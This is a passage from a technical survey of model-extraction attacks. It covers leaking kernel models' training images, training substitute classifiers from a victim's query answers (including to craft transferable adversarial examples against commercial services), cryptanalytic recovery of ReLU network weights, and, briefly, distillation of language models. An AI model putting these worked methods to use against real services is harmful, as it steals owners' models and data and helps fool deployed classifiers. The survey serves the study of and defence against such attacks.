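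Overestimating the number of training images made the attack work better. With the Laplace kernel on CIFAR-10, the attack recovered 77% of the images at the stricter standard using 500 candidates, 91.2% using 600 and 96.6% using 700. An attacker who doesn't know the size of the training set can therefore guess high. The attack also improved when the attacker adjusted a short code that a pretrained image-generation network expanded into a picture, rather than adjusting every pixel. For regression with the Laplace kernel on larger versions of the celebrity photographs, this method recovered 78.6% of the images at the stricter standard.

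The leak also depends on the kernel's width. Barzilai and colleagues varied $\gamma$ for the Laplace kernel between 0.01 and 0.3 and got the best images from intermediate values. When $\gamma$ is very small, the kernel's value is nearly the same for all inputs, and the examples blur together. When it is very large, each example affects only inputs almost identical to it, so the queries miss most examples. *Killing four birds with one Gaussian process* (2018) studied a related kernel model whose predictions also depend directly on the training data, and found that a steeply curved decision function leaks those data. Owners can't easily prevent the leak by choosing an extreme width, because a kernel that is nearly constant or nearly zero everywhere also makes poor predictions.

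## Training a substitute for a neural network

An attacker can copy a neural network by training a second network, a *substitute*, on the first one's outputs. This works on models far too large for equation solving, and the attacker doesn't have to know how the original is built. But training can produce many different sets of weights, and most substitutes do the original's task well without matching its outputs exactly.

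### Why the fit has no guaranteed solution

To copy a multiclass logistic regression, the attacker minimises a loss function that has a single minimum. A hidden layer removes that guarantee. Take the loan network from the introduction:

$$z = \max(0,\; x_1 - 2x_2) - \max(0,\; x_1 - 4) - 1.$$

Listing the network's two neurons in the opposite order gives the same function with different parameters, so there are at least two perfect solutions. Averaging the two lists of parameters turns both neurons into $\max(0,\, x_1 - x_2 - 2)$ and the weights leaving them into $(1-1)/2 = 0$. The resulting network outputs $-1$ for every applicant, which means it rejects them all. If the loss were bowl-shaped, as it is for logistic regression, every point between two solutions would also be a solution.

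Attackers fit such networks by gradient descent, which can stop at a *local minimum*, where no small change to the weights improves the copy but it still doesn't match the victim. A ReLU neuron can also be stuck from the start. If its weighted sum is negative for every query, it always outputs zero and small changes to its weights have no effect, so training can't activate it.

Tramèr and colleagues tested how much this matters on their 20-neuron network, trained on the same census records as their multiclass regressions. With 105 input features and five classes, the network had $105 \times 20 + 20 \times 5$ weights and 25 biases, or 2,225 unknowns. The copy made with 1,112 queries matched it on 98.2% of test inputs and 94.3% of uniformly sampled ones. With 11,125 queries, the figures rose to 99.96% and 99.99%.

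Each answer contains five probabilities that sum to one, so it gives four independent equations. The 1,112 queries therefore gave twice as many equations as unknowns, and a shortage of equations doesn't explain the weaker result. The additional queries probably helped by ruling out wrong solutions that happened to fit the smaller set. They also made the fitting faster. On a laptop, it took 89 seconds with 11,125 queries and 155 seconds with 1,112. At Google's minimum price, the larger attack would cost less than six dollars.

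Across all of Tramèr and colleagues' multiclass data sets, five queries per parameter (5,410 on average) gave copies that matched the victim on more than 99.9% of inputs. With labels only, the researchers used 100 queries per parameter (108,200 per model on average) and got slightly worse copies, which agreed with their victims on 99.16% of test inputs and 98.24% of uniform ones. Searching for the decision boundary, which had helped so much with linear models, gave little benefit over random queries. The researchers doubted that an attacker with a larger budget would save money compared with paying for predictions.

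These victim models had about a thousand parameters each, whereas one image classifier that Jagielski and colleagues attacked has 193 million. At five queries per parameter, copying it would take nearly a billion queries and cost about $480,000 at Google's minimum price. Attackers of large networks therefore try to match the victim's predictions on the inputs they care about instead of recovering every parameter.

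Random inputs work poorly for training a substitute for an image classifier, because random pixels look like static and almost never resemble anything the victim was trained to recognise. In *ACTIVETHIEF*, Pal, Gupta and colleagues (2020) trained a substitute on a victim's labels for 100,000 such images. Its predictions matched the victim's on 10.6% of real photographs, about the same as guessing among the victim's ten classes. Most research on substitutes since 2016 has been about finding better inputs to send.

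### Small steps from a few examples

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, wanted a substitute for reconnaissance. Their aim was to make *adversarial examples*, inputs with small alterations that cause a model to misclassify them while a person still sees the original. Making one normally requires the model's parameters. But an adversarial example made for one network often fools another that does the same task, a property called *transferability*, so an attacker can make them on a substitute. The attack needs only labels and a handful of realistic inputs:

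1. The attacker collects a few inputs of the right kind, such as ten images of each digit, and chooses an architecture suited to the task.
2. The victim labels them, and the attacker trains the substitute on the labels.
3. For each input $x$ with label $y$, the attacker creates a new input
$$x' = x + \lambda\,\text{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial F_y(x)}{\partial x}\right),$$
where $F_y$ is the substitute's probability for class $y$ and $\lambda$ is the step size.
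4. The attacker adds the new inputs to the old ones and returns to the second step.

In the loan example, suppose the victim approves an applicant at $(5,1)$, and the substitute's probability of repayment rises with income and falls with debt. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the next query is $(5.1, 0.9)$. Each step moves in the direction in which the substitute's output changes most, where the attacker learns most from another label. The new queries also stay close to real inputs, so the victim's answers remain informative.

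Each round doubles the set, so six rounds turn 100 inputs into 6,400. To limit the growth, the attacker can generate new inputs from only a random selection of the existing ones in later rounds. If the set doubles three times and then gains 400 inputs in each of the last three rounds, the total is 2,000.

The researchers tried the attack on MetaMind, an online service that had trained a digit classifier on images they uploaded. They knew nothing about its architecture or training algorithm. The classifier was 94.97% accurate. A substitute that started from 150 standard test images reached 81.20%, and one that started from 100 digits the researchers had drawn on a laptop trackpad reached 67.00%. Both were poor copies, but MetaMind's classifier misclassified 84.24% of the adversarial examples made with the first substitute and 78.72% of those made with the second. The alterations were fairly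 large, up to 0.3 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, and the classifier misclassified about 5% of digits even without them.

In a second test, on traffic signs, a substitute with 60.12% accuracy produced adversarial examples that transferred at least as well as those from two substitutes with 71.42%. A substitute's accuracy is a poor guide to how well its adversarial examples transfer. Accuracy does matter to someone who wants free predictions, and later work on model stealing turned to other sources of data. *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) notes that attacks which synthesise inputs in this way have succeeded only on small data sets.

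### Borrowed photographs

The inputs don't have to come from the victim's task. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz copied image classifiers by sending them ordinary photographs of other things. Their attacker doesn't know the victim's architecture or training data, or even what its classes mean. According to *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2019), the attack requires the victim to return the probabilities of all classes and the attacker to start from a public network already trained to recognise images.

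One victim distinguished 200 species of birds with 76.5% accuracy. The attacker sent it 60,000 random photographs from ImageNet, a public collection of 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. Only 1% of the victim's species appear among those classes, yet the copy identified 68.0% of birds correctly. Another victim graded diabetic eye disease with 58.1% accuracy. Its copy reached 47.7%, although the task has no overlap with ImageNet. Across four victims and two sources of unrelated photographs, random queries produced copies with 81% to 96% of the victim's accuracy.

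A network can learn about birds from pictures of dogs and furniture because the victim gives each picture a probability for each of 200 species. These numbers carry information about the shapes and colours the victim associates with each species, and a single label carries much less. When a victim that recognised 256 kinds of object returned only labels, the copy's accuracy fell to between 76% and 84% of the victim's.

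Orekondy and colleagues also tried choosing photographs adaptively. They grouped the pool by its existing annotations and sent more images from groups that had earned a reward, for example because the victim's predictions for them had high confidence. This helped a great deal when the pool of 2.2 million images included the victim's own training data. The bird copy then reached 68.3% accuracy with 10,000 queries, whereas random selection had needed 60,000. With unrelated pools the gains were small, and for eye disease, choosing adaptively from ImageNet lowered the copy's accuracy from 47.7% to 44.6%. That victim gave high-confidence predictions for every image, so its confidence did not help the attacker choose between them.

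They then attacked a commercial service that reports facial characteristics. With about 30 dollars' worth of queries, they obtained copies with 76% to 82% of its performance. Their test sets consisted of the service's own answers, which they had screened by hand, so these figures measure something between accuracy and fidelity.

The adaptive method needs annotated photographs, and Pal and colleagues removed that requirement. Their attack is a form of adaptive retraining in which the substitute's predictions determine which unannotated photographs to send next. They compared several rules for choosing:

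- *Uncertainty* picks the photographs on which the substitute's probabilities are most evenly spread.
- *K-center* picks photographs whose predicted probabilities are furthest from those of everything already queried, which makes the batch varied.
- *DFAL* finds the smallest alteration that would change the substitute's label for each photograph, and picks those that need the least. It sends the unaltered originals.
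- A combined rule uses DFAL to make a shortlist and K-center to remove near-duplicates from it.

All the victims in the table returned only labels. The attacker drew on 120,000 ImageNet photographs for the image classifiers and about 89,000 Wikipedia passages for the text classifiers. The figures measure fidelity on the victim's own test data.

| Victim's task | 10,000 queries, random | 10,000 queries, K-center | 30,000 queries, random | 30,000 queries, K-center | Whole pool |
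|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 91.6% | 95.8% | 97.4% | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 63.8% | 64.2% | 76.8% | 78.3% | 85.0% |
| Traffic signs | 67.7% | 70.9% | 83.8% | 85.9% | 93.7% |
| Short film reviews | 76.5% | 77.1% | 82.4% | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Long film reviews | 71.7% | 77.7% | 79.2% | 82.9% | 86.4% |
| News topics | 74.5% | 75.9% | 84.2% | 86.0% | 90.1% |

K-center beat random selection in every row, but usually by only one to four percentage points. Access to scores made a bigger difference for two of the victim image classifiers. With 10,000 queries, it raised the best fidelity from 72.7% to 86.9% on traffic signs and from 64.2% to 77.3% on CIFAR-10, where 30,000 labels achieved about the same fidelity.

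These substitutes also helped the attacker make adversarial examples that fooled the victim. Pal and colleagues reran the 2016 gradient-step attack for comparison. On traffic signs, 84.8% of its examples fooled the victim, compared with over 93% of those made with their own substitutes, even though the attacker had trained these without any pictures from the victim's task.

### Queries near the boundary, and queries from nothing

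An attacker who does have pictures of the right kind can train a substitute with far fewer queries. *CloudLeak* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2020) uses adversarial examples as queries. The attacker alters each picture until the current substitute misclassifies it, sends the altered picture to the victim, and retrains the substitute on the answer. As with linear models, these queries reveal more than random ones, because the altered pictures lie near the substitute's decision boundary and the victim's labels show where that boundary is wrong.

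The attacker also uses *transfer learning*. They take a large public network, keep its early layers unchanged, and retrain only the last few. This leaves far fewer parameters to learn from the victim model's outputs.

Yu and colleagues attacked two classifiers they had trained on Microsoft's platform and two existing commercial ones, from Clarifai and Face++. The last column of the table is for FeatureFool, their own method of altering images, which works on the substitute's internal representation of an image.

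| Victim | Queries | Cost | Victim's accuracy | Copy from unaltered pictures | Copy from altered pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, traffic signs | 2,150 | $2.15 | 77.9% | 70.0% | 76.1% |
| Microsoft, flowers | 2,550 | $7.65 | 90.7% | 79.2% | 88.1% |
| Clarifai, offensive images | 1,500 | $1.80 | 92.1% | 76.1% | 91.6% |
| Face++, emotions | 2,000 | $1.00 | 72.1% | 58.1% | 70.8% |

Altering the pictures raised accuracy by 6 to 16 percentage points. Most of the copy's accuracy came from the pretrained network and from having suitable pictures, since even a copy trained on unaltered pictures reached at least 80% of the victim's accuracy. Better data is therefore a large part of why the method needed fewer queries than Knockoff Nets, which used 60,000. The method also needs a minimum number of answers to work, because with 430 queries the traffic-sign copy was only 16% accurate.

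In *data-free* attacks, at the other extreme, the attacker has no real inputs. A second network, called a generator, turns random numbers into artificial images to send to the victim. *D-ADD* (2025), a paper on defences, describes two ways of training the generator. It can be trained to produce images that the victim classifies with high confidence, or images on which the victim and the substitute disagree. In the second method, the substitute is trained to match the victim on those images while the generator produces new ones, until few disagreements remain.

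Training the generator requires knowing how the victim's output would change if the image changed slightly. Without the victim's parameters, the attacker has to estimate this with more queries. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*, two well-known attacks that use generators, MAZE and DFME, need millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets needs thousands. A million queries would cost 500 dollars at Google's minimum price. That could still be cheap for a valuable model, but an attacker who can download photographs instead has little reason to pay it.

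### Accurate copies with limited fidelity

Jagielski and colleagues showed that a substitute can come close to its victim's accuracy. Their victim, a network with 193 million parameters, was trained on one billion Instagram images that the attacker couldn't see. The attacker used ImageNet photographs without their labels. A substitute trained on the victim's answers to a tenth of them, about 130,000, placed the correct class among its top five guesses for 84.8% of test images. The same network trained on ImageNet's own labels reached 83.5%, so the victim's answers worked slightly better as training labels than the human annotations. With answers for all 1.3 million photographs, the substitute reached 94.3%, compared with 97.2% for the victim.

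*Semi-supervised learning*, in which a network trains on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones, also reduced the number of queries. The technique used, MixMatch, estimates labels for the images that the attacker hasn't sent to the victim. With 250 queries, a copy of a classifier for photographed house numbers reached 95.8% accuracy and a copy of a CIFAR-10 classifier reached 88.0%. Ordinary training produced less accurate copies even with 4,000 queries. The attacker had a large advantage, because the unlabelled images were the victim's own training set.

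In these tests, fidelity (agreement with the victim) was barely higher than accuracy. With 4,000 queries, the CIFAR-10 copy was 93.3% accurate and agreed with the victim on 94.0% of test images. The victim was 95.75% accurate, so it misclassified 4.25% of images. These figures imply that the copy repeated between about 16% and 58% of those mistakes. It had mostly learned the task from the victim's correct answers, and had picked up only some of the victim's peculiarities.

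Jagielski and colleagues trace the disagreement to three sources of chance in training:

- Training starts from random parameter values, and different starting points lead to different solutions.
- The training program feeds the data to the network in small batches, and their random order affects the path that training takes.
- Graphics processors don't always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way, and tiny numerical differences can grow over many steps.

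To measure the effect of randomness in training, researchers trained ten substitutes on one victim's answers and compared them with each other. They used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing on which such networks are about 90% accurate. When the starting values and batch order both varied, the networks agreed on 93.4% of test images. When both were fixed to the victim's own settings, so that only the processor introduced variation, agreement rose to just 93.7%. Agreement was much lower on adversarial examples (67.1% to 73.6%) and random pixels (60.2% to 65.7%). The networks agreed most often on pictures that were typical of their class.

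They conclude that even an attacker with the victim's exact training set couldn't exceed a fidelity of about 93.4%. This limit is specific to their data set and training method. Copies of the small census network and the digit classifier both reached a fidelity above 98%, and in the distillation experiments by Stanton and colleagues, adding artificial images brought the copy closer to the original. The training images alone don't determine how the victim behaves on other inputs, so the substitute's behaviour there depends on chance. More queries reduce this uncertainty, but they rarely eliminate it for large networks.

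Theoretical results also rule out a general guarantee that an attacker can copy a network efficiently. Jagielski and colleagues construct networks with a single hidden layer of $3k$ neurons whose output differs from zero on at most a fraction $p^{-k}$ of inputs, where $p$ is the number of values each feature can take. With nine neurons and 8-bit pixels, that is at most one input in $256^3$, or nearly 17 million. To copy such a network, an attacker must find the inputs with nonzero output, which in the worst case takes about as many queries. They also cite a result showing that, for deep networks with random weights, learning methods that rely on averages over the data, including ordinary gradient descent, need a number of examples that grows exponentially with depth. Trained networks are seldom so hard to copy.

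### Comparing the attacks

Each of these papers reports a success, but the successes are of different kinds.

| Attack | Attacker's inputs | Victim returns | Queries | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papernot and colleagues | 100 hand-drawn digits, then altered versions | Labels | 6,400 | 79% of adversarial examples transferred |
| Orekondy and colleagues | Unrelated photographs | All probabilities | 60,000 | 81–96% of the victim's accuracy |
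| Pal and colleagues, image victims | Unrelated photographs | Labels | 30,000 | 78–98% fidelity |
| Yu and colleagues | Altered pictures from the same task | Labels or scores | 1,500–2,550 | 97–99% of the victim's accuracy |
| Jagielski and colleagues, MixMatch | The victim's training images, unlabelled | Probabilities | 4,000 | 94–98% fidelity |

The fourth attack uses fewer queries than the second and produces a more accurate copy, but this does not show that it is the better attack, because it starts with much better data and the victims are different. In their 2025 review, Oliynyk and colleagues found that only a small fraction of earlier attacks on image classifiers can be compared with one another. Some combinations of attacker's knowledge and victim's output have no published test, and a quarter appear in only one or two papers each.

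They identify pretrained networks as an advantage that earlier work overlooked. If the public pretrained network was trained on data resembling the victim's, part of the copy's accuracy comes from that network rather than the attack. For instance, a Knockoff copy of a general object classifier starts from a network that can already recognize many of the same objects. Another complication is that many papers on adversarial examples report only transferability, not accuracy or fidelity.

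As a result, nobody can say with confidence which attack on image classifiers is strongest, and older methods remain in use as benchmarks. *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) still uses Knockoff Nets as one of its two attacks and plain training on returned probabilities as the other. It studies *multiplicity*, which means that many different models can do a task about equally well and is closely related to the limits on fidelity. The researchers switch off a random 1% to 10% of the units in one extracted model, repeating this 5,000 times at each of ten levels to produce many slightly different copies.

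Language models are now the most prominent targets of this kind of copying, which is usually called *distillation*. Oliynyk and colleagues explain that distillation can be used to steal a model when the student learns only from the teacher's outputs and trains after the teacher is finished. With a language model, the copier sends prompts and trains another model to produce the answers. One answer may contain hundreds of words, whereas an image classifier returns a single label or a list of probabilities. The copying of Claude that Anthropic reported in 2026 involved more than 250 times as many exchanges as a Knockoff Nets attack had queries, though this does not measure how much the student models gained. The copier mainly wants the victim's abilities, so limited fidelity is not a major problem. A student model that writes working code is useful even if its code differs from the teacher's.

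## Exact recovery of neural network weights from numerical outputs

An attacker who sees the raw outputs of a small ReLU network at full precision can calculate its weights instead of training a substitute. The copy is functionally equivalent to the victim, up to tiny numerical errors, and the attacker needs no realistic inputs. The largest network researchers have copied this way with near-perfect precision has about 100,000 parameters.

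### A function with creases

A ReLU network is piecewise linear, as the loan network in the introduction showed. Its output consists of flat pieces joined along creases. At each crease, one neuron switches between active and inactive (outputting zero). An input on a crease is a *critical point* of that neuron.

Consider a network with two inputs and two hidden neurons, A and B:

$$f(x,y) = \underbrace{2\,\text{ReLU}(3x-6y-3)}_{A} + \underbrace{\text{ReLU}(x+y-2)}_{B}.$$

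Neuron A's crease is the line $x - 2y = 1$, and neuron B's is $x + y = 2$. The attacker knows that there are two hidden neurons but doesn't know their weights.

Carlini and colleagues treat recovering a network's weights as a code-breaking problem. A cipher scrambles a message in rounds that depend on a secret key, much as a network processes an input in layers that depend on its weights. Their attack borrows from differential cryptanalysis, which compares a cipher's outputs for pairs of inputs that differ slightly. They argue that networks should be easier to break than ciphers, since nobody designs a network to resist such attacks.

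### Finding a critical point

The attacker moves along a line through the input space and looks for a change in the output's slope. On the line $y = 1$, the example network outputs 1 at $x = 2$, where the output rises by 1 per unit of $x$. At $x = 6$, it outputs 23 and rises by 7 per unit. The slopes differ, so at least one crease lies between the two points.

Jagielski and colleagues use a faster method than repeated halving to find the crease. If there is only one crease, the two straight pieces must meet there. The pieces here are $x - 1$ and $7x - 19$, which meet at $x = 3$ with a value of 2. A query at $(3,1)$ also returns 2, so the attacker accepts that point as a critical point.

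If the attacker had started from $x = 0$, where the output is flat at 0, the two pieces would have met at about $x = 2.71$ with a value of 0, but the network outputs 1.71 there. The mismatch reveals a second crease (B's, at $x = 1$), so the attacker splits the interval and tries again.

This check can pass at a point where there is no crease. If B's output entered the sum with a weight of $-1$ instead of 1, the pieces would meet at $x = 3.4$, and the network's output there would match the prediction despite the absence of a crease. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge such cases but found them rare in practice.

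### Reading the signature

The gradient, which lists the slope along each input, changes abruptly at $(3,1)$. It is $(1,1)$ where A is inactive and $(7,-11)$ where A is active. B contributes the same amount on both sides, so the difference, $(6,-12)$, comes only from A.

The difference equals A's incoming weights, $(3,-6)$, multiplied by its outgoing weight, 2. The attacker can't separate the two factors, but the ratio of the incoming weights is $1$ to $-2$ whatever the outgoing weight is. A's weighted sum is zero at the critical point $(3,1)$, so with weights $(1,-2)$ the bias $b$ satisfies $3 - 2 + b = 0$, and $b = -1$. The numbers $(1,-2,-1)$ are A's *signature*, its weights and bias up to a common non-zero factor.

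In practice, the attacker measures the jump by adding the outputs a small step to either side of the critical point, then subtracting twice the output at the point. With steps of 0.01 along $x$, this gives $2.07 + 1.99 - 4 = 0.06$, or 6 after dividing by the step. Steps along $y$ give 12. These measurements don't reveal the weights' signs, so the attacker also steps along $x$ and $y at once, which gives 6. Two weights of the same sign would have given 18, so the weights have opposite signs.

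The attacker repeats these measurements for every input feature and every neuron, so the number of queries grows with the number of weights. When a network has several outputs, a neuron's crease can show in all of them, and *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026) uses these outputs to extract signatures.

### The missing sign

The common factor in a signature can be negative. The attacker knows that A switches along the line $x - 2y = 1$, but not on which side it is active. The jump in the gradient can't settle this because of the identity

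$$\text{ReLU}(z) - \text{ReLU}(-z) = z.$$

Applied to A, it gives

$$2\,\text{ReLU}(3x-6y-3) = 2\,\text{ReLU}(-3x+6y+3) + 6x - 12y - 6.$$

The neuron on the right is active on the opposite side. Swapping the neurons changes the network's output only by $6x - 12y - 6$, which has no crease. Both versions therefore have the same crease and jump, so the attacker needs another kind of measurement to tell them apart.

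In a small network, the attacker can change one neuron's weighted sum while holding the others fixed. Moving from $(3,1)$ to $(3.1, 0.9)$ or $(2.9, 1.1)$ leaves $x + y$ unchanged and so doesn't affect B. The output rises from 2 to 3.8 at $(3.1, 0.9)$ but stays at 2 at $(2.9, 1.1)$, where $x - 2y - 1$ is negative. A must therefore be inactive when this expression is negative, so the signature $(1,-2,-1)$ already has the right sign.

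This test generally requires at least as many inputs as neurons in the layer. Deeper in the network it can fail even when each layer is narrower than the one before, because the outputs of a ReLU layer are never negative and the attacker can't produce every combination of values. For networks where the test fails, Carlini and colleagues tried every combination of signs in a layer and checked which was consistent with critical points in the next. There are 1,024 combinations for 10 neurons and about $10^{77}$ for 256.

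*Polynomial Time Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (Canales-Martínez, Chávez-Saab and colleagues, 2023) replaced this search with a polynomial-time method. It uses a *neuron wiggle*, a small change to the input that alters the target neuron's sum as much as possible. In a layer of $d$ neurons, each other neuron's sum typically changes by only about $1/\sqrt{d}$ as much. The attacker applies the wiggle in both directions from a critical point and compares the changes in the output. The larger change is usually on the side where the target neuron is active.

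In a layer of 256 neurons, each of the other 255 changes by about a sixteenth as much as the target. Measured as the length of a vector, their combined change is about equal to the target's, so the total change in the layer is only about 1.4 times larger on the active side than on the inactive side. A single test can give the wrong answer, so the attacker repeats it at many critical points and takes a majority vote.

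*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (Foerster, Mullins and colleagues, 2024) found that for many models the number of correct signs stopped rising after about 25 tests per neuron. Correct signs typically had over 75% of the votes from these tests, while incorrect ones averaged 64%. The difficult neurons had weights close to those of other neurons in the layer, so the attacker could hardly change one without also changing the similar ones.

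### Removing a layer

Once the attacker knows the first layer's signatures and signs, they can calculate that layer's output for any input. They then repeat the attack on the second layer, using these outputs as its inputs, and continue through the last hidden layer. Only the linear output layer is then left. The attacker recovers it by solving linear equations, for which they can reuse earlier queries.

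Deeper layers are harder to recover, partly because the attacker can't set the inputs to a hidden layer directly. Instead, the attacker makes small random changes to the network's input, calculates how they change the values entering the target layer, and solves linear equations for the weights.

Around half of the neurons in the previous layer are also inactive near any given input, and their weights don't affect the output there. Each critical point therefore gives only part of a signature. Suppose a neuron has incoming weights $(1, 3, -2, 4, 5)$. One critical point might give $(2, 6, ?, 8, ?)$ and another $(-1, -3, 2, ?, -5)$, each scaled by its own unknown factor. The entries known in both have the same ratio, since $2/(-1) = 6/(-3)$, so the two partial signatures probably belong to the same neuron. Rescaling and combining them gives all five weights.

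The attacker must also work out which layer a critical point belongs to. Creases from the first layer are straight, while those from deeper layers bend where they cross the creases of earlier layers. Carlini and colleagues mainly looked for matching signatures, which two critical points give if they belong to the same neuron in the target layer. They expected critical points from deeper layers to give inconsistent results, which the attacker could discard.

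Finally, errors grow from layer to layer. In their attack, an error of about $10^{-6}$ in the first layer became $10^{-4}$ in the second, which could prevent recovery of the third. They therefore refined each layer before extracting the next. They used the approximate weights to predict new critical points, located the true ones nearby with further queries, and solved for the weights again. This reduced the relative error from about $2^{-15}$ to $2^{-35}$ or less.

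### What the outputs can't reveal

The attacker never learns the original order of the neurons in a layer or the positive scale of their weights, but neither affects the function, as with the loan network. In this example, the attacker ends up with $6\,\text{ReLU}(x - 2y - 1)$, which equals $2\,\text{ReLU}(3x-6y-3)$ for every input. The attacker solves for each layer using the reordered and rescaled outputs of the layer before it, so the weights found for that layer compensate for the reordering and rescaling.

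A neuron that is never active can't be recovered either, but the copy doesn't need it. Carlini and colleagues found some copies whose weights they couldn't match to the victim's, even though the outputs were almost identical. They suspected that changes other than reordering and rescaling can also preserve a network's function.

### From one hidden layer to eight

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into Cryptanalytic Extraction of PReLU Neural Networks*, trace the problem to Baum's 1991 paper on neural-network algorithms that learn in polynomial time from examples and queries. Liu, Siproudhis and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the Deep*, begin with Fefferman's 1994 proof that the outputs of a network with sigmoid (smooth, S-shaped) activation functions determine its architecture and weights, apart from trivial changes such as reordering neurons.

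Jagielski and colleagues developed the first practical attack that needed only ordinary queries, and used it to recover networks with one hidden layer. An earlier theoretical method required the victim to return gradients, and another attack measured the electromagnetic emissions of the chip running the network. Jagielski and colleagues' copies of handwritten-digit classifiers with 12,500 to 50,000 parameters matched the victim on all 10,000 test images. With 100,000 parameters, the copy and the victim disagreed on two images.

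Despite that agreement, the copy had large errors elsewhere. About one in 10,000 gradient measurements was wrong, and one wrong weight also made the neuron's bias wrong, which affects every output the neuron contributes to. When Carlini and colleagues tested the method on a network of similar size, the copy's raw output differed from the victim's by as much as 28 on inputs sampled from a much wider range than real images. With their own attack, the corresponding error was about $10^{-8}$.

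Carlini and colleagues also recovered networks with two and three hidden layers. Their attack used about 66,000 queries on a network with two hidden layers of 10 neurons each, compared with about 4.2 million for an earlier attack by Rolnick and Körding. The earlier attack failed in ten attempts when the layers had 20 neurons each.

| Attack | Hidden layers | Parameters | Queries | Precision of the copy |
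|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jagielski and colleagues | 1 | 100,000 | 1.2 million | Same label on 99.98% of test images |
| Carlini and colleagues | 1 | 100,480 | 3.0 million | Output error at most $4 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 2 | 4,020 | 370,000 | Output error at most $7 \times 10^{-13}$ |
| Carlini and colleagues | 3 | 1,110 | 230,000 | Output error at most $9 \times 10^{-8}$ |
| Liu and colleagues | 8 | about 6,800 | 300 million | Relative error at most 0.003% on 75% of inputs |
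| Liu and colleagues | 8 | about 25,000 | 930 million | Relative error at most 0.04% on 74% of inputs |

Canales-Martínez and colleagues applied the neuron wiggle to an image classifier with eight hidden layers of 256 neurons and 1.2 million parameters. They recovered all but ten of the signs in 30 minutes on a 256-core computer. This suggested that much larger networks could be extracted, but it was not a complete extraction because they assumed that the attacker already had every signature.

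Foerster and colleagues then combined the signature and sign methods in one program. They extracted a digit classifier with two hidden layers and 16,721 parameters in 98 minutes, compared with at least 150 minutes using earlier methods. For larger models, finding signs took as little as 0.002% of the total time, so finding signatures had become the bottleneck. On a network with eight hidden layers of 16 neurons, they had recovered only 6 of the 16 neurons in the fourth layer when they stopped the attack after 36 hours.

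In a paper at the cryptography conference EUROCRYPT 2026, Liu and colleagues identified two reasons for this failure. One is that a critical point in a deep layer often gives too few independent equations. Suppose the target neuron applies weights $(w_1, w_2, w_3) = (1,2,3)$ to the outputs of three active neurons, but the layer before them has only two active neurons. Changing the input can then vary the three outputs in only two independent ways. If the first and third outputs always change by the same amount, the attacker learns only that $w_1 + w_3$ is twice $w_2$.

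Another critical point of the same neuron may supply the missing information. If the second and third values move together there, the attacker learns that $w_2 + w_3$ is five times $w_1$. Together, the two facts give weights in the ratio $1:2:3$. Liu and colleagues required more equations than unknowns, so that points from different neurons would be very unlikely to fit by accident. In the fourth layer of one network, the original method could use about 6% of the critical points, and the new one used at least 90%.

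The other reason is that critical points from deeper layers can produce matching signatures after all, if the same neurons between the target layer and the deeper one are active at both points. The attacker then mistakes a deeper neuron for one in the target layer. To detect this, Liu and colleagues used the layers already recovered to predict where each crease should continue, and checked up to 100 places on it. A crease that bends unexpectedly must have crossed an unknown neuron, so it belongs to a deeper layer. Further tests removed most of the remaining false signatures.

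They also used the most reliable wiggle results to help solve a system of equations for the remaining signs, so they didn't have to try every combination. The complete attack recovered two networks, each with eight hidden layers of eight neurons, one trained on digits and one on small photographs. It took under two hours for the digit network and about 19.5 hours for the photograph network.

The attack recovered 99.7% and 99.9% of the weights that could affect the output, but these percentages mostly reflect the first layer, which contains over 90% of each network's weights and is the easiest to recover. In some deeper layers, the attack missed more than a tenth of the relevant weights. Liu and colleagues therefore also measured *coverage*, the share of inputs for which none of the missing weights affects the output. Coverage was 75% for the digit network and 73% for the other.

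One missing weight in the digit network accounted for much of the loss, affecting 11% of inputs. More queries would not have found it. The weight connected two neurons, and the first was inactive at every critical point of the second, so the weight never contributed to a measured jump. The copy gave wrong outputs on inputs where both neurons were active.

Width also caused problems. On a network with eight layers of 16 neurons, the complete attack stopped at the seventh layer, where it recovered only 12 signatures, all imprecise. When Liu and colleagues supplied the correct earlier layers, they recovered over 93% of the relevant weights in every layer from the fourth onwards. Accumulated numerical error therefore seems to be the main obstacle.

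At Google's minimum price from 2016, the queries for the 100,480-parameter network would cost about $1,500. The queries for the photograph classifier, which is a quarter of the size but has eight layers, would cost about $470,000.

### Other activation functions and convolutional networks

The attack can also work on neurons with activation functions other than ReLU, as long as the function has a crease. Chen, Dong and colleagues extended it to PReLU, which multiplies negative sums by a learned slope $s$ instead of replacing them with zero. They considered slopes between 0 and 1, the usual range.

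If neuron A were a PReLU neuron with $s = 0.1$, the gradient would jump by $0.9 \times (6,-12) = (5.4,-10.8)$. The ratio of the weights is still $1$ to $-2$, so the signature can be read as before. But the sign test for ReLU fails, because the output now changes on both sides of the crease. Moving from $(3,1)$ to $(3.1,0.9)$ raises the output by 1.8, and moving to $(2.9,1.1)$ lowers it by 0.18. In this small example, the larger change shows the sign, and the ratio between the changes gives the slope of 0.1.

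Chen, Dong and colleagues developed general methods for finding signs and slopes together, and tested the full attack on networks trained on random data and on handwritten digits. Each experiment needed only one processor core. They also found that reading signatures from gradient jumps doesn't work when a layer is much wider than the one before it, a limit that also applies to the ReLU attack.

Their attack also works when the victim returns only the probabilities of the few most likely classes. As with softmax regression, the log-ratio of two probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding raw outputs, which is again piecewise linear.

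Smooth activation functions such as the sigmoid have no creases, so this method can't be used on them. Fefferman's proof shows that their outputs can still contain all the information needed to recover the weights. Research on other functions has continued. For example, Asselineau, Derbez and colleagues presented *Cryptanalytic extraction of deep neural networks with non-linear activations* at the CRYPTO conference in August 2026.

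Convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, apply the same small set of weights at every position in an image. Many also use max pooling, which keeps only the largest of several neighbouring values. Since $\max(a,b) = b + \text{ReLU}(a-b)$, pooling adds more creases but keeps the function piecewise linear.

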